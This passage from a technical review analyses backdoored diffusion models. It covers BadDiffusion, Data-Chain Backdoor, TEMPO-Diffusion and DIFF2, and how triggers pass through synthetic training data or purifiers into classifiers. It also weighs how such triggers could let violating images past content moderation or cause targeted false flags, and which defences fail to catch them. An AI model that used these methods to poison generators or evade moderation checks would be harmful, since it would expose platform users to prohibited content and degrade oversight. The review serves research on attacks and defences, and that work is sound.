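That score comes from a classifier for explicit images, and the study defined success partly by whether this classifier flagged the result. The success rate is therefore less alarming for a service that checks its output, since a similar filter might catch many of the same images. If the study's classifier flagged images from 98 of 100 triggered requests and a company's own filter caught 90 of those, eight of the flagged images would reach users.

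The filter does not protect against an attacker who chooses a harmless-looking target, such as a logo or an ordinary picture with a small mark in it. It also does not protect a moderation team that has switched it off to collect explicit training images. To detect the attack, someone on that team would have to notice explicit pictures in the wrong categories.

### Who can supply the trigger?

The main objection to BadDiffusion and the attacks modelled on it is that near-perfect success in the laboratory matters little if nobody can activate the backdoor in practice. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that an outsider cannot normally choose the starting noise on a victim's machine, because the victim's own software draws it at random. They conclude that attacks which depend on that noise "have little practical value", however well the attacker hides the trigger,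 unless the backdoor can also activate naturally at a rate the attacker controls.

Random noise is practically impossible to mistake for a large trigger. In the black-and-white example above, the noise would need an average seven times its typical variation, which happens in fewer than one in 100 billion images. With a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, the typical variation is 1/√16, or 0.25, and the average would reach 0.5 or more in about 2.3% of images. But a small pattern is harder for a model to learn. When Chou and colleagues used a grey square of that size, the resulting images were hardly closer to the hat than a clean model's.

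According to Aiken and colleagues, an earlier attack called DevilDiffusion does rely on noise that happens to contain the trigger. This answers the objection but makes the backdoor easier to discover. If it activated in 2.3% of images, a tester who generated 1,000 would expect to see it 23 times.

The objection is also weaker when users supply the input images. Chou and colleagues gave a backdoored model damaged pictures to repair. It repaired those without the trigger but produced the target image when the trigger was present. Anyone who can upload a picture to an application can include that kind of trigger.

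| Location of the trigger | Who normally controls it | Does the objection defeat the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The victim's software | Yes, unless the pattern can occur by chance |
| Picture to repair | Whoever provides the picture | No, if outsiders can provide one |
| Prompt | Whoever writes it | No, if the writer uses the trigger |
| Control image | Whoever provides it | No, if outsiders can provide one |
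| Requested class | The user, as part of normal work | No |

The last row describes TEMPO-Diffusion's own backdoor, which activates when someone requests a particular class of image, such as one type of traffic sign. The victim triggers it by using the generator as intended.

A prompt trigger can work in the same way, but the attacker has to choose the word carefully. On a public image service, the attacker can type the trigger. Inside a company that generates its own training images, someone on the team has to type it unknowingly. A made-up word like "mignneko" would probably never come up, but an everyday word might come up during testing. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 200, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of meeting it. If it occurs in one in 100,000, the chance is about 1%, but the backdoor will also rarely affect the team's images.

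Control images pose a similar problem. An attacker could put the pattern on pictures posted online and hope the team uses some as source images. The published experiments do not test this route, and resizing or compression could weaken a faint pattern.

Some attacks need no trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes how poisoned training images can make a text-to-image model add a particular brand's logo to its pictures, even when no prompt mentions the brand. Because it has no trigger, this attack is not a backdoor in the sense used here, and the argument about starting noise does not apply to it. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a compromised software package can also determine what a generator draws, even when the model's weights are clean.

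Most of these backdoors would do little to help an attacker weaken a classifier, even if the attacker could supply the trigger. BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and the ControlNet attack all produce a fixed target image. A team that asked for 5,000 pictures of cars and received 100 copies of the same hat would probably notice, and a routine search for duplicates would remove most of the copies even if the team missed them. To get into a training set unnoticed, a backdoor would have to produce varied, plausible pictures that share some small feature. Aiken and colleagues' backdoor and Lu and colleagues' Data-Chain Backdoor were both designed to do this.

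## Experiments that pass a backdoor to a classifier through synthetic images

A backdoored generator can damage a moderation system through its training data only if developers train the system on generated images. Several teams train moderation systems this way, and some use generators that other people made or altered.

### Moderation models that learn from generated images

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a moderation model with 4 billion parameters that Google trained partly on synthetic images. The model checks images for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Google generated about 10,000 training images for each of these three policies and added 120,000 real images from the web, so about a fifth of the 150,000 are synthetic. It also generated a set of borderline cases, which would raise that share, but does not give the size of the set. The synthetic images came from Imagen,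 Google's own generator, so Google did not depend on third-party weights to make them.

Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, built a filter for unsafe prompts and images. They made 480,000 unsafe training images with other people's generators, SDXL Lightning and SDXL Turbo, which are fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL. They made another 20,000 examples by slightly altering prompts and images to fool filters. Of their 500,000 safe images, 400,000 came from an existing collection of generated pictures and 100,000 from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs.

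In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers for other systems to use, so that the numbers for unsafe material are close to those for a safe equivalent. They explain that ethical and practical constraints prevent anyone from collecting real unsafe images at scale, so they generated them with a version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned for explicit pictures and an "uncensored" version of FLUX. Third parties had modified both generators, but nothing suggests that either has a backdoor.

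Other developers spread the risk by using training images from several generators. The detector described in *FlowGuard* (2026), which looks for unsafe content before a generator has finished the picture, was trained on images from Stable Diffusion, Qwen-Image, PixArt and Flux.

### How the mark travels

Lu and colleagues' Data-Chain Backdoor works in three stages. First, the attacker chooses a target class, such as golf balls, adds a trigger to the training images of that class, and trains the generator on them with their normal captions. A user then downloads the generator and uses ordinary prompts to create pictures of every class. The generated golf balls look normal but carry the trigger. Finally, the user trains a classifier on these images, and it learns to associate the trigger with golf balls. The attacker can then add the trigger to a picture of something else, and the classifier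 will tend to classify it as a golf ball.

The attacker does not need to control the starting noise, a requirement that weakens many earlier attacks on generators. The attack is also a form of clean-label poisoning, meaning that the labels are correct, so a reviewer who compares each image with its label will find no mistakes.

To see why the trigger can override the rest of the picture, suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 5 points for "dog" and 0 for "golf ball". If it has learned to add 7 points to "golf ball" whenever the trigger is present, the scores become 5 and 7. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with exponentials, which here gives

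e⁷ ÷ (e⁷ + e⁵) = 0.88

so the classifier is 88% confident that the dog is a golf ball.

A classifier may not learn such a large bonus if it can already recognise golf balls by their shape, because the trigger then does little to reduce its errors during training. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, note that early researchers had this problem when they only stamped a fixed pattern on correctly labelled images. Those researchers got better results by also making the objects harder to recognise, which forced the classifier to rely on the pattern.

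### Results on ordinary object classifiers

Lu and colleagues first tested the attack on CIFAR-10. They trained a generator from scratch, then trained a classifier on a 1:1 mixture of real and generated images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so the mixture had 100,000 images. If the attacker had marked the whole target class, about 5,000 images in the mixture, or 5%, would carry the trigger.

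The table compares this with a direct attack, in which the attacker poisons the same share of the classifier's real training images without using a generator. SIG is a pattern of wave-like stripes. LC makes the object harder to recognise. Narcissus and COMBAT use fine patterns that the attacker optimises using another classifier.

| Trigger | Whole class marked: direct | Whole class marked: through generator | Half marked: direct | Half marked: through generator |
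|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |

The generator reproduced the simple stripes intact, and they worked slightly better than in the direct attack. The finer patterns became much less effective. All four triggers did worse when the attacker had marked only half the class, because the generator then reproduced them less consistently. In their summary, Lu and colleagues give a range of about 60% to nearly 100%, which covers only the case where the attacker marked the whole class. It is fair to assume this of an attacker who trains and publishes the generator. Someone who can only slip images into another developer's training set would probably get results closer to those in the last column, or worse.

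A classifier trained only on the real images had a clean accuracy of 93.8%. Adding images from the SIG generator raised it to 94.20%, even though some of them were poisoned, and adding images from a clean generator instead raised it to 94.53%. The backdoor therefore lowered clean accuracy by 0.33 points, or about 33 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. But a team would normally compare the result with its old classifier, see an improvement, and conclude that the synthetic images had been a success.

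Lu and colleagues do not report how often a clean classifier predicts the target class when an image contains the trigger, so some of the successes may not be due to the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning an existing generator

Few people would download a new generator that draws only small pictures of ten kinds of object. They are more likely to download an altered copy of Stable Diffusion, which takes few resources to make but was harder to get working. Fine-tuning alone, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 on marked images with the COMBAT trigger and ten ImageNet classes, gave an attack success rate of 2.5%.

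They give several reasons for this. The autoencoder blurs fine patterns, the denoiser tends to remove what is left as if it were noise, and a model already trained on a huge number of images does not easily learn a small new detail. The trigger also appeared in images of other classes. A trigger that appears in every class does not help the classifier tell them apart, so training does not push the classifier to learn it.

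Lu and colleagues raised the success rate to 46.5% by replacing COMBAT's varying patterns with a single smoother one, training the generator to keep marked and unmarked images apart, and including unmarked images of the other nine classes. With only the first two changes, the rate was 0.2%.

The SIG stripes did better again:

| Generator | SIG | Smoothed COMBAT | Clean accuracy with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
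| None (direct attack) | 75.6% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Trained from scratch | 66.8% | 51.6% | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.7% | 46.5% | 84.8% |

The last row needs caution because, in the fine-tuning experiments, Lu and colleagues made the triggers stronger at test time than in training, by 25% for SIG and by a factor of 2.5 for COMBAT. They did this "for stability" and do not report the presumably lower results at the original strength. A real attacker could do the same, since the attacker controls what they upload, but a stronger pattern is easier to see.

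Two established defences, both from before 2020, failed to stop the attack. Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a classifier that are least active on clean images, on the theory that they store the backdoor. Lu and colleagues found no level of pruning that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that would push any image into a given class, and flags a class if that change is unusually small. It did not flag the backdoored classifiers. Both methods examine only the finished classifier, so these results don't show whether a team could catch the problem earlier, in the generated images.

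The attack also worked when real images were scarce or absent. In one test, Lu and colleagues kept a pre-trained CLIP model frozen and trained only a simple final layer on synthetic images. The attack's success rate reached 64.5% with smoothed COMBAT and 60.3% with SIG. This experiment is their most relevant to moderation, because developers in that field often build on large pre-trained models, but the images still came from CIFAR-10 and the backdoor's target label was "airplane".

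### Traffic signs and a magenta square

Aiken and colleagues tested whether a different kind of backdoor could pass to a classifier through synthetic images. When a user asks their TEMPO-Diffusion generator for the victim class, it adds a small magenta square to some of the pictures. They used CIFAR-10 and two traffic sign datasets: GTSRB, with 43 classes of German signs, and their own CALISA, with 40 classes of Canadian and US signs. They trained the classifiers only on generated images, so no real images could weaken the effect.

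In the "same-class" version, the marked picture shows what the user asked for, so its label is correct. In the "all-to-one" version, the marked picture can show any other class. A user who asks for a stop sign might get a yield sign with a square on it, and the training set would label it "stop". In the "one-to-one" version, the marked picture always shows the same other class.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate on test images for two samplers, the original slow one and then the faster DDIM.

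| Data | Clean generator | Same-class | All-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% / 11.0% | 96.5% / 49.2% | 95.0% / 69.4% | 90.6% / 69.7% |
| GTSRB | 3.9% / 2.7% | 28.4% / 17.6% | 98.5% / 79.0% | 80.3% / 98.5% |
| CALISA | 2.5% / 0.7% | 64.4% / 28.6% | 86.9% / 96.5% | 100% / 53.8% |

The first column of results is a control, in which the square rarely misled a classifier that had not been trained on poisoned images. Lu and colleagues' experiments lack this control.

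The high numbers on the right depend on pictures that do not match their labels. A team that checked its synthetic images, by eye or with another classifier, would remove many of these mismatched pictures. The same-class results, which range from 18% to 96%, are a better guide to the risk for a careful team. Aiken and colleagues suggest that same-class images might escape even manual inspection. This seems doubtful with a magenta square, since about one in ten pictures of the victim class had one. They chose magenta so that software could count the squares easily. They say that subtler marks are possible, but they did not test any.

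The number of marked images does not explain the spread in attack success. With the original sampler, the square appeared in 8.8% of the victim class on CIFAR-10, or about 440 of 50,000 training images. It appeared in 11.7% on CALISA, or about 117 of 40,000, and in 11.5% on GTSRB. DDIM produced the square about as often, but the attack's success fell by roughly half on CIFAR-10 and CALISA. Size may partly explain the difference between datasets, since the same square covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1/256 of a CALISA one. The uncertainty about the sampler's effect matters in practice because an attacker who publishes a generator cannot choose the user's sampler.

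The one-to-one attack was meant to make the classifier mislabel images from only one class, but the classifier tended to give the attacker's chosen label to any image with the square. Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method is not yet suitable for such selective attacks.

Clean accuracy changed little. On CIFAR-10, the paper's results table shows drops of 0.8 to 4.7 points compared with a clean generator, although its text mentions a drop of about 12%. On the traffic signs, the largest drop was 2.3 points.

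### When the backdoor fades on the way

Older evidence suggests the opposite. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on data containing a standard attack on classifiers, in which the attacker puts a patch on images of various classes and labels them all as the target class. They then trained some classifiers on the poisoned data and others on the diffusion models' output.

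On ten ImageNet classes with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 87% of the time against the classifier trained directly on the poisoned images and 0.65% of the time against the one trained on generated images. At 5% poisoning, the rates were 99% and 56%. On Caltech15, an attack using a different patch succeeded against the classifier trained on generated images 48% of the time at 1% poisoning and 65% at 5%.

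The drop occurred because at low poisoning rates the generator often drew the patch on a correct picture of the target class. The label was then correct, so the classifier could fit the label with less reliance on the patch. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest using a generator as a defence, to turn mislabelled images into correctly labelled ones. Their results do not contradict Lu and colleagues', because the SIG stripes, unlike the patch, were designed to survive this change. They show that ordinary poisoning can largely disappear in the generator. The proposed defence also reduced clean accuracy on Caltech15 from nearly 100% to about 90%, because the classifiers were trained only on generated images.

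Xiang and colleagues also found that existing clean-label triggers work less well on generated images than on real ones. They measured a clean classifier's confidence in the correct answer after adding the trigger to images of the target class. High confidence means the object is still easy to recognise, so a new classifier is less likely to learn the trigger. On a ten-class ImageNet set, average confidence was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits this explanation, but the averages on a set of pet photographs were 0.29 and 0.30, which hardly supports it.

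They solved this by adding the trigger to the latent during generation, which raised attack success by 46% on average. But their attacker tampers with the training images as they are generated instead of publishing altered weights, so a user who downloaded an unaltered generator and ran it privately would not be exposed to this attack.

Results for language models are similar. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), ordinary poisoning appeared in less than 1% of the text that a poisoned model generated, while poisoning designed to spread appeared in up to 70%. In both fields, a backdoor seems unlikely to pass strongly to the next model unless someone designed it to.

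### What it could mean for a moderation system

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images that break its rules and its classifier normally catches 9,000 of them, a recall of 90%. Suppose also that the classifier has a backdoor that makes it label images containing a trigger as benign, and an attacker has put the trigger on 100 of the images. At the 63.7% success rate from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion experiment, about 64 of those 100 would pass, compared with 10 without the trigger.

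If q is the share of violating images with the trigger, a the attack success rate and R₀ the normal recall, the new recall is

R = (1 − q)·R₀ + q·(1 − a) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.363 = 0.895

so recall falls from 90% to about 89.5%. If the 63.7% applied only to images that the classifier would otherwise have caught, 67 would pass instead of 64, and recall would be 89.4%.

The platform would find it hard to notice a drop this small. If it measured recall on a random sample of 1,000 violating images, chance alone would typically shift the result by about one point. A fixed test set without the trigger would show no drop. Meanwhile, the attacker would get more than six times as many images through.

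The attacker could also make the classifier treat the trigger as a sign of prohibited content. Suppose the platform receives a million innocent images and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000. If 100 of the images carried the trigger, the classifier would flag about 64 of those instead of one. False flags would rise by only 0.6%, but all the extra ones would affect people the attacker had chosen. The attacker would have to get the trigger into those people's posts, for instance by adding it to a campaign picture that supporters were likely to share. Complaints would make this version of the attack easier to discover.

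An attacker can achieve either result without a backdoor. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got four moderation models to reject harmless images by making almost invisible changes to them, with a success rate of 84%. An attacker who can do that has less reason to wait months for a platform to train on the right generator. The advantage of a backdoor is that the same pattern works on any image, so the attacker does not need to compute a new pattern for each image or have a similar model to practise on.

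Which of the two versions is feasible depends on what the team generates. Muneer and Woo used SDXL Lightning and SDXL Turbo only for unsafe images. The classifier would have learned to treat a trigger planted in either generator as a sign of unsafe content, so the trigger could have caused false flags but not let violating images through. To let them through, the trigger has to appear in images that the team labels as safe. Some teams generate such images, sometimes unintentionally. In Poppi and colleagues' data, 39% of the images generated to be unsafe turned out to be safe.

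### Why the moderation case remains an inference

No published experiment appears to show a backdoor passing from a diffusion model to a content moderation classifier through synthetic images. The nearest result is in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), where direct changes to the weights of moderation models produced backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time, even under policies the attackers had not prepared for. Moderation models can therefore hold a backdoor, but these backdoors were not transmitted through generated images.

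Content moderation differs from the existing experiments most in its classes. Lu and colleagues tied the trigger to a single phrase, "golf ball", and their user typed that phrase to get the training images. A "benign" class covers every acceptable picture, and a team would request such pictures in thousands of ways. Google's prompts combine a topic, a setting, a region and an artistic style, and one is for a Pointillist painting of a gunman in a market. An attacker would have to make the trigger appear across a wide range of prompts without having to guess them in advance, and keep it out of the prohibited images. Nobody has shown that this is possible. A narrow category, such as a particular extremist symbol, would be closer to the golf ball experiment.

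Another difference is that most classifiers in the two studies were small networks trained from scratch, while Google's moderation model started from a pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters. That model may already recognise violence well enough to rely little on a trigger. The CLIP experiment is some evidence against this, since using a frozen pre-trained model did not prevent the attack. But in that experiment the final layer learned only from synthetic images.

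Real images dilute the trigger. If a share g of a class's training images is generated, and a share m of those carries the trigger, then the share of the whole class with the trigger is g × m. This was 0.5 × 1, or 50%, in Lu and colleagues' main experiment, and about 25% in the half-marked version. With Google's mixture of real and synthetic images in every class, it would be at most 20%. If the synthetic images came equally from four generators and only one had a backdoor, the maximum would fall to 5%.

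Lu and colleagues did not test shares this low. In Aiken and colleagues' same-class experiments, poisoning 9–13% of the victim class produced modest to almost complete attack success, though the trigger was a bright square. Using several generators should therefore help, but no experiment has established a safe share.

Finally, platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures. This would probably degrade fine patterns such as COMBAT's, as the autoencoder did, but broad stripes might survive because they held up better in the autoencoder. Neither study reports a test with this kind of processing, and an attacker who could not see the classifier's outputs would have to guess how strong to make the trigger.

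### Defects that need no attacker

A classifier can learn misleading cues from generated images even if no one involved is malicious. Muneer and Woo's unsafe images all came from two closely related generators, SDXL Lightning and SDXL Turbo, while their safe images came from other sources. If the two generators share a slight peculiarity of colour or texture, the classifier could learn it as a sign of unsafe content. It might then flag a harmless picture made with SDXL Turbo and miss a violent photograph. Muneer and Woo did not test for this. Their filter was 92% accurate on images generated from human-written prompts, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on photographs.

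They do mention other gaps. All their prompts are in English, and the images do not reflect how different cultures judge the same content. The safe photographs also do not match the unsafe scenes, so a classifier could mistake a common background for a sign of unsafe content.

Labels can be wrong too. A prompt for an unsafe picture does not guarantee an unsafe picture, and Poppi and colleagues give the example of a caption about fraud that produces an ordinary office. In their data, 82.8% of the generated captions were unsafe, and 30.5% of all pairs combined an unsafe caption with a safe image. A team that labelled each image by its prompt would therefore be wrong about

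30.5 ÷ 82.8 = 37%

of the images from unsafe prompts. Poppi and colleagues used two existing classifiers to label the images instead. When people checked a sample of 1,000 pairs, they agreed with 81% of the image labels. This is a large improvement, but it also passes on whatever mistakes those classifiers make. Google took a similar risk when it had its Gemini model label the training images for ShieldGemma 2.

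Generated test images can hide such problems. Google used its own synthetic image pipeline to create its internal test set for ShieldGemma 2. On sexual content, the model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 88.6% on that set. It was 64.2% on an outside collection of real and generated images, relabelled to fit Google's policies. The two sets contain different proportions of violating images, which affects the score, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the synthetic data. It is still a good reason to test on images from another source.

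Training data may lack some kinds of image altogether. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) evaluates four detectors of AI-generated images that were first trained on Stable Diffusion pictures of everyday COCO scenes, with no explicit content. A platform using them to find AI-generated pornography would be applying them to a kind of image absent from that training data. The study also includes versions of three of the detectors with further training on social media images, some of them explicit.

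A team can find many of these defects by testing on varied real images, because, unlike a backdoor, they affect ordinary pictures.

An attacker can also exploit a defect that nobody planted. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) queried Falconsai's popular detector of explicit images and, using only its outputs, searched for alterations to photographs of faces that affected those outputs differently for different demographic groups. With the right alterations, they could use the detector to sort people by group, a task its developers never intended. Cerreta and Costa did not trace the bias to synthetic training data, but a classifier could acquire a similar bias from a biased generator.

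## Diffusion models inside filters and detectors

Purifiers and reconstruction-error detectors both run a diffusion model on the upload being judged, so a fault in the model's weights can affect the result directly, without first carrying over into another model through training. Researchers have planted backdoors in purifiers and measured the damage, but the danger to detectors has so far only been inferred.

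### How purification works

Purification adds noise to an upload, then uses a diffusion model to remove that noise before the image is classified. The process is meant to also remove adversarial changes, which are tiny, often at most 8 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

In their 2024 study of backdoored purifiers, Li and colleagues normally add noise up to step 75 of 1,000. At that step on the schedule that Ho and colleagues published, the image has a weight (√ᾱ_t) of about 0.97 and the noise has a weight of about 0.25. This noise weight corresponds to about 31 brightness levels, so the noise is typically four times as large as the biggest hostile change. It masks the hostile pattern but leaves shapes and colours recognisable. The diffusion model then fills in plausible fine detail, which is unlikely to include the pattern.

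*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers mostly smooth adversarial changes to an image or redirect the effects of those changes, and rarely restore the clean image.

A purifier must add enough noise to remove the hostile pattern, but not so much that the model redraws parts of the image that matter. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy on hostile images peaked at about step 50 and then fell slightly. According to *NADD* (2026), purifiers often use little noise to keep ordinary images usable, which limits their protection against strong attacks.

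### A backdoor in the purifier

In Li and colleagues' DIFF2 attack, the attacker publishes an altered diffusion model. The victim tests it, finds that it works, and puts it in front of a classifier the attacker has never seen. In a variant, the victim fine-tunes a clean model on data that the attacker has partly poisoned.

The trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation across the whole image, which purification should remove. The attacker designs it to mislead classifiers, then trains the diffusion model to reproduce it as if it were a normal part of the image. The model still removes other adversarial perturbations. Unlike BadDiffusion, the attack doesn't depend on the starting noise, so anyone who can upload an image can supply the trigger.

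The main tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after purification. Accuracy with the trigger is calculated as 100% minus the attack's success rate at causing any wrong answer.

| Dataset | No trigger, clean purifier | No trigger, backdoored purifier | Trigger, clean purifier | Trigger, backdoored purifier |
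|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 5.9% |
| CelebA | 75.4% | 75.3% | 62.8% | 29.5% |

The paper describes a reduction in accuracy of over 80%, which is close to the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on that dataset fell by 70 percentage points. On CelebA it fell by 33 points, partly because the trigger already lowered accuracy somewhat with a clean purifier.

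A victim who tested the purifier against known attacks would also have found little wrong. On CIFAR-10 images altered with PGD, a standard attack, accuracy was 86.3% with the clean purifier and 84.5% with the backdoored one.

The attack worked less well when the victim's classifier differed greatly from the one used to design the trigger. It succeeded 78–79% of the time against three conventional networks but only 35% against a vision transformer, a design common in newer image models. Forcing a specific wrong label worked 10.4% of the time on the transformer, about what chance would give with ten classes. When Li and colleagues also used a transformer to design the trigger, these rates rose from 35% to 57% and from 10.4% to 37%. On ImageNet pictures at 256×256 pixels, the attack caused errors 74% of the time against a conventional network and 46% against a transformer.

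Poisoning only 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning data, or about 150 images, gave an attack success rate of 41.5%, and poisoning 1% raised it to 74.9%.

DIFF2 mainly removes the protection that the purifier was supposed to provide. Its trigger is an adversarial pattern that might also fool an unprotected classifier. Li and colleagues also tried using an ordinary patch in the corner of the image as the trigger and having the purifier add the adversarial change. This attack succeeded in 80–87% of cases on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 9 to 21 points, enough for a careful buyer to notice.

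None of these experiments used a moderation classifier. A platform's resizing and compression might weaken the trigger. Cropping could too, since the attack success rate fell to about 10% when the pattern covered only a quarter of the picture.

### What happens to certified robustness

Diffusion models can also help provide a mathematical guarantee against small changes. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, has a diffusion model clean each one, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer leads by enough, no change below a certain size can overturn it. The limit is

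R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the noise strength, p_A and p_B are the shares of copies that receive the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.5, and 90% of the copies are labelled "violent" and 10% "benign", R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

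Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly despite any change to the image up to a chosen size. For a size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report 61.4% for ordinary images with a clean diffusion model and 59.8% with a backdoored one. For images with the trigger, certified accuracy fell from 59.8% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.4% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100.

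Certified accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images was higher for changes up to 1.0, at 17.4%, than for changes up to 0.5. Li and colleagues suggest that larger changes disrupt the trigger. But any image certified up to 1.0 is also certified up to 0.5, so a single system cannot produce both numbers. The researchers may have used more noise for the larger size, although they state one noise level for the whole experiment.

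Even with the backdoor, a certificate for an ordinary image holds for changes within its limit, so a trigger can change the verdict only by altering the image more than that limit.

### Countermeasures against DIFF2

Li and colleagues tried limiting how much the purifier could change each pixel. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, the DIFF2 attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time, while accuracy on other hostile images fell to 33.4%. Doubling the limit restored most of the normal protection but did not stop DIFF2.

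Training the classifier on adversarial images worked better. Under attack, these classifiers made errors in 22–28% of cases, but they already misclassified 18–27% of ordinary images, so the trigger added little. The defence also lowered clean accuracy to 74–82%, compared with 87–88% for ordinary classifiers. An attacker who prepared for this defence and used a stronger trigger raised the error rate to 50–62%.

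They also tested a way to find the backdoor before the diffusion model is used. The tester adds so much noise to ordinary pictures that almost nothing of them remains, has the model rebuild them, and classifies the results. A clean model should produce varied pictures, while a backdoored one tends to produce pictures with the trigger, which the classifier puts in the same class.

Entropy measures this variety. If 100 pictures fall evenly into ten classes, their entropy is 3.3 bits. If 90 fall into one class and the other 10 are spread evenly over the remaining nine, the entropy is about 0.8 bits.

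Across ten clean and ten backdoored models, entropy clearly separated the clean models from those built to force one label. It was less reliable for models built to cause any error, whose scores overlapped with those of the clean models. Li and colleagues expect the check to miss triggers that are not themselves hostile patterns.

### What later work has added

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats the warning that a backdoored purifier could compromise a whole system. *When the World Lies* (2026) supports the point about testing, though it studies a different kind of model, one that helps control a machine by predicting what it will observe next. Three of the four poisoned models passed every check on clean data, so an attacker could train several and publish the one that looked most normal.

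Most other work examines how well an unaltered purifier performs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers who know about the defence can break DiffPure, the best-known image purifier. A platform that relies on a public purifier therefore has a weakness even if nobody has tampered with the weights.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that reads web pages and chooses products. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the defence. A diffusion purifier kept the agent's accuracy at 85% against visible changes designed to survive web compression. JPEG compression and other methods that need little computation kept it at 40% or lower, at settings that did no more harm to clean pages than the diffusion purifier did.

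The purifier also made the agent less accurate on questions about text in photographs. Accuracy fell by 35.7 points when the purifier shrank the photographs to 256×256 pixels, as existing purifiers often do, and by 4 points when it worked on overlapping tiles at full size. A moderation system that had to read a slogan on a banner would probably face the same problem.

Purification at this quality is slow. Lin and colleagues needed about a second for each cleaned copy of a web page and combined the answers from four copies. Purifying a million uploads this way would take about 1,170 GPU-hours, or $2,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. There appears to be no public account of a large platform doing this, so DIFF2 describes a risk in a possible design.

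### Detecting generated images by reproducing them

An early detector called DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and back again, then has a trained classifier examine the differences. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, found a cheaper method that needs no training. They pass the image through a generator's autoencoder and measure

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

E compresses the image x, D expands it again, and d measures visible difference. Stable Diffusion generates its pictures with a decoder like D, so the autoencoder can reproduce them closely. A photograph usually contains detail that the decoder cannot produce exactly.

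The method works best with the right autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 if every generated image ranks ahead of every photograph and about 0.5 for guessing on their balanced test:

| Source of the images | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 |
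| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 |

To cover several generators, AEROBLADE tries all three autoencoders and uses the smallest error.

Better generators have made reconstruction error a less reliable way to detect generated images. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain that a photograph's reconstruction error comes from both its distance from anything the model would produce and the randomness of the reconstruction. As generators improve, that distance shrinks and the randomness hides it.

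Their remedy is to reconstruct the image twice and compare the errors:

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

Here x′ is the reconstruction of x, and x″ is the reconstruction of x′. Suppose a pixel in a photograph has a value of 0.60, the nearest value the model would produce is 0.58, and each reconstruction adds a random shift of 0.05. The first reconstruction gives 0.63, an error of 0.03, and the second gives 0.68, an error of 0.05. A generated pixel that starts at 0.58 has an error of 0.05 both times. The first error alone would suggest that the photograph was the generated image. The two errors differ by 0.02 for the photograph and by 0 for the generated pixel, so the difference correctly identifies the generated image. This works only if the random shift is similar both times.

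Qi and colleagues report that their detector makes 20–30% fewer mistakes than the best earlier one. In their two harder experiments, average accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6% in one and from 94.8% to 96.4% in the other.

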